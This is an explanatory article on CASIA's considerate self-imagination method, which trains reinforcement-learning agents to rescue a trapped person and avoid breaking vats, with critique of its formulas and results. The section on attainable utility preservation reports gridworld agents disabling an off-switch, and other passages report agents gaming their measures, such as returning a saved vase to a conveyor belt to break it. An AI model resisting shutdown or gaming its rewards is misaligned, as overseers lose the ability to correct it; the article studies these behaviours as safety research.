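# CASIA's considerate self-imagination method for altruistic AI agents

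## The problem of indifferent agents and the ideas the method joins

Considerate self-imagination is a method for training artificial agents to help others and avoid needless damage when their task rewards neither. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent estimates how each action would change what it and a nearby agent could each still achieve, and it adjusts its reward by both estimates. Haibo Tong, Enmeng Lu, Yinqian Sun, Zhengqiang Han, Chao Liu, Feifei Zhao and Yi Zeng first posted the method online on 31 December 2024. Five of the seven belong to Zeng's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA).

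Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, based their test on a famous story about Sima Guang (1019–1086), a historian and statesman of China's Song dynasty. As a boy, he was playing with other children when one of them fell into a huge vat of water. The others ran away in panic, but Sima Guang broke a hole in the vat with a rock, the water ran out, and the child survived. Tong and colleagues add that he would not have broken the vat on an ordinary day.

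A learning agent in his place, rewarded only for reaching the far side of the courtyard, would smash the vat if it blocked the shortest path and walk past it if it didn't, whether or not a child was inside. Researchers call the needless breakage a side effect, meaning a change to the environment that the task did not call for. Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that an objective covering only one part of the agent's surroundings "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest (quoted in *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). This indifference causes side effects, and it is also why the agent would leave the child in the water.

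### Rewards and Q-values

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the state, which on a small grid means the positions of the walls, the vats and the agent. It takes an action, such as moving left or smashing, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the agent tries to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that comes ten steps later counts as about 0.90 if γ is 0.99, and about 0.35 if γ is 0.9.

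The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\gamma^{2}r_{t+3}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\,\right]$$

An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value. Q-learning, the standard way to find these values, starts from guesses. After each step, it moves the guess for the action just taken slightly towards the reward received plus γ times the estimated value of the best next action. On a small grid, the guesses fit in a table. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, which can also estimate Q-values for states the agent has never visited.

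An agent can compute an intrinsic reward for itself, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places, and add it to the reward it gets from the environment. Tong and colleagues treat both kinds of indifference as cases of missing reward, and they add two intrinsic rewards, a penalty for side effects and an empathy term for the other agent.

### Borrowing from the mind and from the brain

The CASIA paper justifies these rewards with ideas from psychology. People draw on their memories to imagine the future, and they can reason about what others believe, want or feel, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, or cognitive empathy. It differs from emotional empathy, which is sharing another's emotion. A bystander may work out that the child in the vat is terrified without feeling any terror. Tong and colleagues regard theory of mind as a prerequisite for altruistic motivation. It is not enough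 by itself, since the bystander may understand the child's terror and still walk on, so the method turns its estimate of the other's situation into a reward.

Zeng's laboratory also works with spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by timed pulses, as biological neurons do. In the common leaky integrate-and-fire model, each unit has an electrical potential *u* that rises with the incoming current *I* and leaks back towards a resting level:

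$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=-\left(u-u_{\text{rest}}\right)+R\,I(t)$$

Here *R* is the resistance of the cell membrane, and τ sets how fast the potential changes. When *u* crosses a threshold, the unit emits a pulse and resets.

Considerate self-imagination copies cognitive functions of the brain rather than their neural mechanisms. A program can copy a function, such as working out another's situation, with ordinary arithmetic, but to copy the mechanism, its parts would have to work as the brain's parts do. Tong and colleagues did swap spiking units into their network, without changing its layout or the method's formulas, and they took the good results as a sign that the method is "essentially model independent". That independence is useful to engineers, but it also means that the spiking version is no evidence that brains produce altruism in this way.

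### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Turner and colleagues worried that designers might notice and correct a faulty reward function only after it had caused harmful side effects, such as a factory robot wrecking expensive equipment. Because nobody can list every such accident in advance, they proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals.

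Alongside its task reward *R*, the agent receives a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$ and learns separate Q-values for each. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i}\left|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i}Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator is the total change in the agent's prospects, the denominator puts that change on a common scale, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three auxiliary goals have values of 10, 8 and 6 if the agent waits, and 4, 8 and 9 if it smashes a vat. The changes are 6, 0 and 3, so the numerator is 9, and the denominator is 24. At λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty for smashing is about 0.25, against a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Above λ = 1, the agent never went to the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and reduced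 every auxiliary value to zero, for a net reward of 1 − λ, which is negative.

The formula counts gains as well as losses, as the third goal in the example shows. Counting gains helps deter an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent about to be shut down can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the switch raises its auxiliary values, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In a gridworld (a small world of square cells) with an off-switch, the variant that counted only losses disabled the switch. The full version, with a planner that looked nine steps ahead, left it alone. A simpler version without the planner failed, because a comparison over a single step captures only a small part of the difference. The CASIA side-effect penalty, by contrast, counts only losses.

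The penalty also depends on what the agent compares the world with. An agent that uses the starting state incurs a penalty even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. When agents instead used a world in which they had never acted, they earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt, and it broke. AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at the same step.

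Perhaps the most surprising finding is that the auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues drew each goal by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so none had anything to do with crates, vases or people, yet five goals were enough to discourage side effects. They explain this by correlation between goals. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and a damaged machine with every goal that needs the machine, so damage to the designers' true goal tends to appear as damage to unrelated goals as well. Without such correlation, one would expect to draw an enormous number of random goals before one happened to discourage side effects.

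That result comes from grids with dozens of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of game worlds with billions of states, where Q-values for purely random goals would have taken far too much experience to learn. They used a single auxiliary goal taken from a neural network that had learned to compress the agent's observations. At the default settings, their agent earned 98% of an unpenalised agent's reward with just over half the side effects. A cruder random goal helped a good deal on one of the four tasks and only slightly on the others. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapted AUP to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced AUP's Q-values with arbitrary scores from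 a panel of overseers and tuned λ during operation.

None of this helps the child. In the terms of *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), the futures that AUP protects are the agent's own options. Smashing a vat changes those options no matter who is inside, so AUP penalizes a rescuer as well as a vandal. Tong and colleagues call such agents "overly conservative".

### Valuing someone else's situation

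To give an agent a reason to rescue, a designer has to put the other's situation into its reward, although the agent rarely knows what the other is after. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, took their cue from the golden rule. Their agent, Empathic DQN, learns ordinary Q-values for its own task. It then constructs an imaginary state in which it and the other agent have changed places, and it values that state by its own standards. A second network, which chooses the actions, learns from a weighted target:

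$$y^{\text{emp}}=\beta\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]+(1-\beta)\,\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_{\text{swap}},a')$$

The selfishness parameter is β. At β = 1 the agent is a standard DQN, and at β = 0 it pursues only what it takes to be the other's reward.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on a robot that shared a room with a randomly wandering cat. The robot earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed operative, up to 500 steps. In a collision, whichever of the two was above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed robot ended the episode, and a harmed cat left the room. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer, because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually found ways to survive without harming the cat. In a second test, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth a little less to its collector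 than the one before. The division was most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They coded the swap of positions by hand, and it worked even when the robot could not see the cat. The algorithm handles only one other agent. It also cannot learn which rewards apply to which agents. A fall hurts most bodies, but plugging into a wall socket may benefit a robot and will not benefit a cat. Tong and colleagues stress this last limit, because an agent that values the child's position by how well it serves the agent's own errand will misjudge that position whenever the two have different aims. The formula also does not protect objects, so an Empathic DQN agent has no reason to avoid breaking the vat when no one else is in the courtyard.

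One way round the problem of differing aims is to use the other's own values. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, start from another remark by Amodei and colleagues: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." What matters on this view is the effect on others. Their agent finishes its task in some final state *s′*, after which others use the same space, and its reward for the last step is

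$$\alpha_1 r_1+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

where $r_1$ is its own reward, each *V* is a value function that some other agent might have, and *P(V)* is the probability of that function. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". In one kitchen test the next cook had an allergy, so the agent spent two extra steps disinfecting the room. A comparison agent that judged the future by its own abilities spent one step on ordinary cleaning, which left the allergic cook unable to work at all. More caring was not always better. In a crafting game a small α₂ led the first agent to return a shared key at little cost, while a large one had it hauling materials for its successor, and the average reward of the two fell.

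This approach requires information about other agents' value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that wrong value functions may lead the agent to do harm, and that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Tong and colleagues object that such value functions are hard to obtain in real environments.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021), which Tong and colleagues do not cite, trains a helper without using the other agent's goals. The helper instead maximises the other agent's choice. In the simplest version, choice is the number of different states the other agent could reach within *n* steps; in larger worlds, it is an entropy measure of how varied those states are. The reasoning resembles the case for random goals in AUP, since having more options helps with most goals.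 In one test, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open so that the other agent could reach an apple. In another, the apple lay in a dead end, and a helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the entrance. Few states are reachable from a dead end, so keeping the other agent out kept its measured choice higher. A longer horizon fixed this. The helpers had no task of their own to give up and no penalty for breaking things.

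Tong and colleagues argue that earlier work studied side effects and altruism separately, and so may not be able to settle how an agent should weigh its own task, damage to its surroundings and another's rescue when all three conflict. This slightly overstates the limits of *Be Considerate*, whose agent could weigh all three if it had its own task and separate value functions for the child and the owner of the vat. But somebody has to supply those two functions. Tong and colleagues set out to make an agent weigh all three from its own experience alone, which none of the earlier methods does.

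## How the agent imagines effects on itself and on others

The CASIA agent keeps two sets of Q-values. A DQN estimates the first set and chooses every action. The second set is for made-up goals that the agent never pursues. The agent uses these values only to measure how much an action expands or limits what it or someone else can do later.

### Random goals and imaginary spaces

Before training starts, the program generates random reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$ (30 in the experiments). Each assigns a random number, at least 0 and less than 1, to every combination of state and action. Tong and colleagues treat each function as defining an imaginary space, a copy of the real environment with $R_i$ in place of the task's reward. In one space the agent may get the most reward by standing in a corner while the vat is whole, and in another by pacing beside the broken pieces.

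Nobody has to build these copies. Actions have the same consequences in all of them as in the real environment, so a real step, in which action *a* takes the agent from state *s* to *s′*, is also a valid step in all 30 spaces. For each space, the agent uses it to compute a target:

$$y_i=R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$$

This is the usual target of Q-learning. For AUP's auxiliary goals, Turner and colleagues moved the old estimate towards it whether the target was higher or lower. Tong and colleagues keep whichever of the two is larger, so an estimate can rise but never fall:

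$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow\max\left(y_i,\;Q_i(s,a)\right)$$

This works well in a deterministic world, where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. If every estimate starts at or below the true value (zero works, since no random reward is negative), the target cannot exceed the true value either, so the estimates rise to the true value and stop there. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) used nearly the same update in its gridworlds. Its rule for learning which states the agent can reach also assumes a deterministic environment.

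The argument fails when an action's outcome depends on chance. Suppose an action leads one time in ten to a state worth 10, and otherwise to a state worth nothing. Ignoring discounting, its true value is 1, but the rule records 10 after the first lucky result and never corrects it. *Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) gives the same update as Lauer and Riedmiller's 2000 method for teams of learning agents, and explains that such methods may miss the best solution when the same action can lead to different states. Other people can cause this variation. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a learner can treat them as part of its surroundings, but its surroundings then change whenever they change their behaviour. The problem does not arise in the vat experiments because the trapped person never moves unaided.

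It may still seem odd that random goals register a broken vat at all. They do because an irreversible act leaves the agent with fewer situations to choose from. Take a simplified courtyard of ten cells, where each cell has one random reward while the vat is whole and another once it is broken. While the vat is whole, the agent can settle in the best of twenty situations, because it can always break the vat later. Afterwards only ten remain. The best of twenty random numbers between 0 and 1 averages about 0.952, and the best of ten about 0.909. If the agent loses that difference at every step from then on, with γ = 0.99, smashing the vat costs it about 4.3 in value. (This ignores the time it takes to walk to the best cell.)

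Falling into a vat is worse, because it confines the agent to one cell. In the experiments, the agent stays there until the episode ends, whatever it does. Tong and colleagues call this a very important feature of the environment, because it gives the agent an experience in common with the trapped person. Early in training, while it acts at random, the agent can fall into vats and learn how little anyone can achieve from inside one.

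### Doing nothing as the standard of comparison

A Q-value of 40 is neither good nor bad until the agent has something to compare it with. Tong and colleagues consider three baselines.

Measuring change from the starting state makes the agent responsible for other people's changes too. Krakovna and colleagues showed this problem in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. With two of the three measures of change they tried, agents that used the starting state took the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore a dish once the customer has eaten it.

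The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats in that world too, so the meal no longer counts against the agent. But once the agent does something that makes its world differ from the baseline, the difference remains, and the agent receives the same penalty or reward at every later step. An agent that had freed someone from a vat would keep being rewarded for the rescue until the episode ended, which would give it a reason to delay reaching its goal.

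Like AUP, the CASIA method compares each action with doing nothing at that step (a baseline called stepwise inaction), so each action counts only once. Doing nothing always scores zero, even when a child is drowning nearby, so an agent that doesn't help misses a reward but is never penalized.

This baseline has known weaknesses. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. They add that directly comparing states misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact when the states are compared, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Q-values include expected future rewards, so they capture some delayed effects. The delay hardly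 matters in the vat courtyard, because smashing the vat breaks it and frees the person in a single step.

### From two estimates to one reward

The side-effect penalty averages the losses that an action causes to the agent's own values, with ∅ again standing for doing nothing:

$$R_{\text{nse}}(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\min\left(0,\;Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right)\right|$$

The minimum sets every gain to zero, so the method lacks AUP's safeguard against disabling an off-switch. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, penalising only losses also failed to prevent the agent from disabling the off-switch, though the researchers add that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes. Tong and colleagues wanted an agent that intervenes, but their courtyard has no off-switch, so their experiments do not test the effect of losing this safeguard.

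The method also omits AUP's denominator, so the size of the penalty depends heavily on the discount factor. $Q_i$ can approach 100 when γ is 0.99 but cannot exceed 10 when γ is 0.9. A designer who changes γ may therefore have to choose the weights again.

The empathy term applies the same values to the other agent's situation, $s^{\text{others}}$:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Q_i(s^{\text{others}},a)-Q_i(s^{\text{others}},\varnothing)\right)$$

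Here gains and losses both count, which gives the agent a reason to help and a reason not to harm. Both terms then join the reward from the environment:

$$R_{\text{total}}(s,a)=\frac{R_{\text{env}}(s,a)-\alpha R_{\text{nse}}(s,a)+\beta R_{\text{emp}}(s,a)}{(\alpha+\beta)/2}$$

The weights α and β control how strongly the agent avoids damage and how strongly it favours the other's interests. Because of the denominator, the formula reduces to $R_{\text{env}}/\alpha-R_{\text{nse}}+R_{\text{emp}}$ when the two weights are equal. Raising both from 1 to 20 therefore reduces a goal reward of 1 to 0.05 and leaves the intrinsic rewards unchanged.

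At each training step, the agent acts, updates all the $Q_i$, computes the two terms and stores the step in memory with its total reward. The DQN learns from random batches of these stored steps. The agent doesn't recompute stored rewards, so those from early steps are based on poor estimates and stay in memory until newer steps replace them.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the experiments. An agent stands next to a vat with a person inside, and there are three imaginary spaces.

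| Imaginary space | Agent's value if it does nothing | Agent's value if it smashes | Person's value if the agent does nothing | Person's value if the agent smashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Smashing changes the agent's own values by −3, 0 and +3. Only the loss counts, so $R_{\text{nse}}=3/3=1$. The person's values rise by 5, 3 and 4, so $R_{\text{emp}}=12/3=4$. Each step costs 0.01, and with α = β = 10 the smash scores

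$$\frac{-0.01-10\times 1+10\times 4}{10}=2.999$$

When the vat is empty, the empathy term is zero and breaking the vat scores (−0.01 − 10)/10 = −1.001. Reaching the goal adds only about 0.1 on this scale, so the agent would not break an empty vat to take a shortcut. Ten extra steps subtract only 0.01, so the agent would cross the courtyard to help someone.

If β falls to 2 while α stays at 10, the rescue scores (−0.01 − 10 + 8)/6, or about −0.335, and the agent leaves the person where they are. With these numbers, rescue beats doing nothing only when β is above 2.5. Equal weights do not guarantee a rescue either. If smashing lowered the agent's own values by 5 instead of 1, the rescue would score −1.001, the same as smashing an empty vat in the first case. Rescue comes first because, at the weights the designer picked, the person stands to gain more than the agent stands to lose, and not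 because the method has a rule that puts people ahead of property.

### A gap in the empathy term

The example takes for granted that the person's values rise when the agent smashes the vat. The empathy term as Tong and colleagues print it does not deliver this. $Q_i(s^{\text{others}},a)$ is the value of taking action *a* from the trapped person's position, and someone in a vat stays there whatever they do. Whether they smash or wait, the next state is the same (unless there is another vat within reach), so the value of the future cancels out:

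$$Q_i(s^{\text{others}},\text{smash})-Q_i(s^{\text{others}},\varnothing)=R_i(s^{\text{others}},\text{smash})-R_i(s^{\text{others}},\varnothing)$$

Only the difference between two random numbers remains. Its average is zero, and over 30 imaginary spaces its typical size is about 0.07. Read literally, the term gives the agent almost no reason to rescue anyone.

The authors probably intend to compare the person's situation after the agent's action with their situation after the agent has done nothing. If $V_i(s)$ stands for the value of the best action in state *s*, that would be

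$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(V_i(s^{\text{others}}_{\text{after }a})-V_i(s^{\text{others}}_{\text{after }\varnothing})\right)$$

The paper's pseudocode supports this reading, since it records the other's next state after each action, which the printed term never uses. The comparison would also take little computation. A trapped person does not move, so their situation after the agent does nothing is the same as their present one, and the agent needs no simulator to find it. The trained agents did free people, so the program presumably computes something like this comparison.

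The values in $Q_i$ presumably depend only on one's own position and the condition of the vats. If they also depended on the other person's position, the agent would have no experience of the situation it needs to value when it imagines exchanging positions. It can fall into a vat, but it never finds itself there with the person standing outside in its old place. The laboratory released its program as the SmashVat example in BrainCog, its software for brain-inspired AI, and anyone reproducing the method should check the printed term against that code.

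### What the agent imagines

Tong and colleagues introduce imagination with a child whose mother asks it to sweep the floor. The child avoids a table with water bottles on it because it can picture knocking one over and having to clean up. Their agent instead looks up values it has already learned and subtracts one from another. It does not simulate a sequence of future events, whereas AUP's planning agents did so using a model of their world.

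This could still count as imagination on a broad definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) describes imagining as representing without aiming at things as they actually are, and the value of a goal that nobody has might fit that description. The timing is harder to reconcile with the word, because Tong and colleagues write that the agent anticipates consequences before it acts, yet in their pseudocode it acts first and computes both intrinsic rewards afterwards. Those rewards train the DQN, which then picks each action from its own Q-values, so deleting all 30 imaginary spaces after training would not change anything the agent did.

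The agent also has to break vats to learn how harmful it is to break one, whereas a child can guess what a falling bottle will do without having dropped that one. For the first 500 of 10,000 training episodes, the agent acts at random. This is harmless on a grid, but a robot learning the same way in a real courtyard would break many vats before it learned to avoid them.

### Whether this is theory of mind

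Psychologists often test theory of mind with a false-belief task. In a common version, a doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and a second doll moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks a child where the first doll will look for it. The correct answer is "in the basket", which requires the child to keep track of a belief they know is wrong. A child who answers "in the box" has only reported where the marble is. Between the ages of about three and five, children learn that other people's beliefs may differ from their own, according to Simply Psychology's *Theory of Mind in Psychology*.

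The CASIA method could not pass such a test. The agent sees the whole grid, and $s^{\text{others}}$ is the true state of that grid from another position, so the method cannot represent a belief that differs from the facts. If the person in the vat wrongly thought that help was already coming, or that the vat was unbreakable, the calculation would not change. The method does not represent the person's wishes either. The agent takes the other's position, which is one ingredient of theory of mind, but the values it assigns to that position are its own.

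Tong and colleagues have a reasonable answer to part of this. Random goals are unrelated to either agent's task, so they avoid the problem Empathic DQN has when agents' aims differ. The agent also does not have to infer the other's goals from behaviour, which Tong and colleagues consider too complex and too slow. They argue that because the two agents share an environment, its effects on each should be similar.

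That last step assumes the other has the same abilities as the agent. A waterproof robot that could climb out of a vat would learn that vats are harmless, so it would have no reason to break one with a child inside. The designers of the experiment avoided this problem by making vats trap the agent too.

The method also assumes that having more options is better for the other person. This is usually true of someone who has fallen into a vat, but the agent would also rescue someone who had climbed in on purpose. In a family home, such an agent would have a reason to open the stair gate for a toddler, who could then fall.

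### Where the altruism comes from

Tong and colleagues write that their agent helps others without an explicitly specified reward function. This is accurate about the environment, where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal, -0.01 for each step and 0 for a rescue. The reward has no terms for vats or trapped people, which is an advantage over writing a separate bonus for every emergency a designer can think of.

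The designers specified that gains to the other agent count in favour of an action, and they set how much with the weight β. If β were zero, an agent with the same value estimates would be indifferent to the person in the vat, and if β were negative, it would use those estimates to find ways to trap people. The agent learns from experience which actions help, but it prefers them because the designers made β positive. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism does not depend on the agent understanding human morality.

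## What the vat experiments show

Tong and colleagues built their own test because they thought existing safety benchmarks did not capture conflicts between helping someone and leaving the surroundings undamaged. The test is set in a courtyard, a 7-by-5 grid with walls, a goal and at least one vat. In four of the six layouts, a person is trapped in a vat. At each step the agent can move up, down, left or right, smash, or do nothing. A smash breaks every vat directly next to the agent, up to four at once. The person never moves, and the agent is trapped too if it walks into a vat. The task reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly.

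The discount factor was 0.99. The agent acted randomly for the first 500 training episodes. The share of random actions then fell steadily to 1% and stayed there for the last 500 episodes. The agent chose its other actions with a small network of about 33,000 adjustable weights. Tong and colleagues ran the training six times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and averaged the results from the last 100 episodes of each run. Each result therefore covers 600 episodes, and a rescue rate of 99.8% means that the agent failed once, possibly because of one of the remaining random actions.

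### The six layouts

In the two basic layouts, a single vat stands on the shortest path to the goal. If the vat is empty, the agent must either break it to take the shortest path or leave it intact and take a longer one. If someone is inside, breaking the vat both rescues them and clears the path, so the rescue damages the courtyard but doesn't delay the agent. In the side layout, the occupied vat is off the path, so the agent must take extra steps as well as break the vat to rescue the person.

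The two C-shaped layouts have more than one vat. When the vats are empty, the errand again conflicts with avoiding damage, and when someone is trapped, both goals conflict with rescue. The last layout, smash-and-detour, tests whether the agent can rescue someone without needless breakage. Smashing from the left of the trapped person also breaks an empty vat, while a longer route lets the agent smash from above and break only the occupied one.

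### Who gets rescued, and why

Tong and colleagues ran an ablation, training the agent with and without each intrinsic reward. With neither reward, the agent is a plain DQN. Each cell below gives the percentage of vats left intact, then the percentage of episodes in which the agent freed the person.

| Layout | Task reward only (plain DQN) | Task reward and side-effect penalty | Task reward and empathy term | Full method |
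|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, empty | 3.8 / – | 99.5 / – | 0.7 / – | 99.2 / – |
| Basic, occupied | 1.3 / 98.7 | 99.7 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 |
| Side, occupied | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.2 / 99.8 |
| C-shape, empty | 49.9 / – | 66.6 / – | 49.7 / – | 66.6 / – |
| C-shape, occupied | 50.2 / 0.3 | 73.3 / 0.2 | 49.8 / 99.8 | 50.2 / 99.5 |
| Smash-and-detour | 97.3 / 3.5 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 56.1 / 100.0 | 51.9 / 99.7 |

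A high rescue rate alone does not show altruism. Plain DQN freed the person in 98.7% of episodes in the basic occupied layout, but it was only clearing its path, and it broke the vat almost as often when nobody was inside. The side and smash-and-detour layouts are better tests because a rescue there requires the agent to go out of its way. Plain DQN's rescue rate was 0% in the side layout and 3.5% in smash-and-detour, while the full method reached 99.8% and 99.7%.

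Five of the eight C-shape figures for intact vats lie within half a point of 50%, which suggests that these layouts have two vats each. If so, plain DQN broke one vat in nearly every episode of the occupied C-shape. Since it rescued almost nobody, that vat was the empty one, which it broke to reach the goal while leaving the person in the water. The full method also broke about one vat per episode, but it broke the one with the person inside.

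In the basic layouts, the agent trained with the full method broke an empty vat in 0.8% of episodes and an occupied one in 99.8%, the distinction Sima Guang made. Neither intrinsic reward produced this behavior alone. With only the penalty, the agent left the person in the vat, and with only the empathy term, it broke the empty vat to take a shortcut.

The penalty-only agent rescued almost nobody, as one would expect without an empathy term, though it had the same kind of value estimates as the full method. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes a similar result in simple learning agents that try to keep their internal state in balance. These agents shared food reliably only when a partner's internal state affected their own. Perceiving that the partner was in need did not by itself lead them to share.

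Tong and colleagues also compared their method with Empathic DQN, which values another's position by the standards of the agent's own task. They report the results only as plotted paths and training curves. Empathic DQN did well in the basic and C-shaped occupied layouts, where the person's vat was close to the shortest path, and poorly in the side and smash-and-detour layouts. It also broke empty vats to save time. Tong and colleagues conclude that its empathy is not strong enough. This apparent weakness may partly reflect the value they chose for its selfishness parameter, which they do not report. Bussmann and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour changed a good deal with that setting.

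### Damage the method did not prevent

In a summary table, Tong and colleagues give their method a tick for avoiding side effects, and their key defines a tick as success in all six layouts. Their results for the empty C-shape contradict this. The full method left 66.6% of the vats intact there, against 49.9% for plain DQN, so it prevented only about a third of the damage.

The average may combine runs with very different results. If there are two vats, a run in which the agent always broke one would score 50%, and a run in which it spared both would score 100%. Four runs at 50% and two at 100% average 66.7%, almost exactly the published figure. Tong and colleagues do not give results for separate runs, so this split is an inference, and agents that wavered from episode to episode could produce the same average. If the split is real, the method failed in four of six runs on one of the two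 layouts where nobody needed rescuing.

The empathy term is probably not the cause, since the penalty-only agent also scored 66.6%. One possible cause is how the agent explores. While it acts at random, one action in six is a smash, so it may spend much of its early training among broken vats. Its value estimates rise only with experience. Until it has learned what it could achieve with the vats whole, breaking one doesn't lower those estimates, and the penalty stays near zero. An agent that settles into smashing early may never gather the experience that would correct it. Anyone with the released program could check this by recording the penalty during training.

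Smash-and-detour has a similar problem. Tong and colleagues plot a path on which the agent goes the long way round and spares the empty vat, and they present this as the behaviour they had hoped for, but the averages show that it did not always happen. The count of intact vats includes the person's own. If the layout had only two vats, rescues in 99.7% of episodes would leave at most about 50.2% intact. The reported figure is 51.9%, so there must be at least three. With three vats, an agent that broke only the occupied one would leave 66.7% intact. The trained agents broke an average of about 1.4 vats per episode, or more if the layout has more than three.

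There is no evidence here that the side-effect penalty reduced needless breakage during a rescue. The agent left 56.1% of the vats intact without the penalty and 51.9% with it. This difference is too small to attribute to the penalty, because with three vats, a single run in which the agent broke one more vat per episode would lower the average by 5.6 points.

Tong and colleagues noticed that the penalty made little difference wherever a person was present. They tentatively suggest that sparing vats is also in the other person's interest, so the empathy term already discourages needless breakage. This fits the logic of the random goals, since a freed person has more situations to choose from while a second vat is still whole. But the evidence is thin. The basic and side layouts have only one vat, so a rescuer has no other vat to spare. In the occupied C-shape, the agent spared the empty vat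 without the penalty, but it may have had no reason to break it once the occupied one was gone. Smash-and-detour is the only layout designed to tempt a rescuer into extra damage, and the empathy term did not prevent it there.

The summary table also lists all three methods as reaching the goal in every layout. Tong and colleagues report no success rates or step counts for this, so the only evidence that the agent reaches the goal after a rescue is the plotted paths.

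### Changing the weights and the network

Tong and colleagues set the weights α and β equal to each other at several values between 1 and 20, and also tried two unequal settings. The results were nearly the same in most layouts, and the researchers describe the method as robust. When both weights were 1, the penalty could be too weak, and the agent smashed vats to save time in the two layouts without a person.

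Most of this test kept α and β equal and raised them together, which changes only how much the task reward counts. How much damage a rescue can justify depends on the ratio of β to α, which only the two unequal settings varied. A fuller test would lower β until the agent stopped rescuing people, to show how close the chosen weights were to that point. Tong and colleagues do not state the weights for the main runs in the text or the table of training settings, so a reader cannot tell how far those runs were from the setting that failed.

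For the spiking version, Tong and colleagues fed the same picture of the grid into the network at every time step, and the first layer learned to turn it into pulses. Because a pulse either happens or does not, the usual training method has no slope to follow, so they substituted a smoother function when adjusting the weights. The spiking agents also performed well. They rightly call this a natural outcome, since the spiking network only had to learn from the same kind of rewards.

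### Comparisons and cases left out

The simplest baseline would have been a plain DQN with a hand-written bonus for freeing the person and a penalty for each broken vat. It would probably have done very well in these six layouts. The argument for considerate self-imagination is that nobody has to write such rewards. Tong and colleagues tested only vats, but supporting that argument would require testing the same unmodified method in several kinds of emergency, such as a locked room or a blocked exit.

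The CASIA team also discussed how their method differs from that of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues but did not test the two against each other. Such a test would have shown how much an agent loses by judging another's situation through its own values. They did not run the original AUP either, although the penalty-only agent is similar to it.

The agent's score came from the last stage of training, in the same layout where it had practised. Tong and colleagues describe the method as task-independent and expect it to generalise, but they did not test a trained agent in a new courtyard. They also did not test it with a person who moves, so the update rule's weakness in unpredictable surroundings did not affect the results. With several people in the courtyard, the agent might have had to choose whom to free first, but the empathy term as printed covers only one person.

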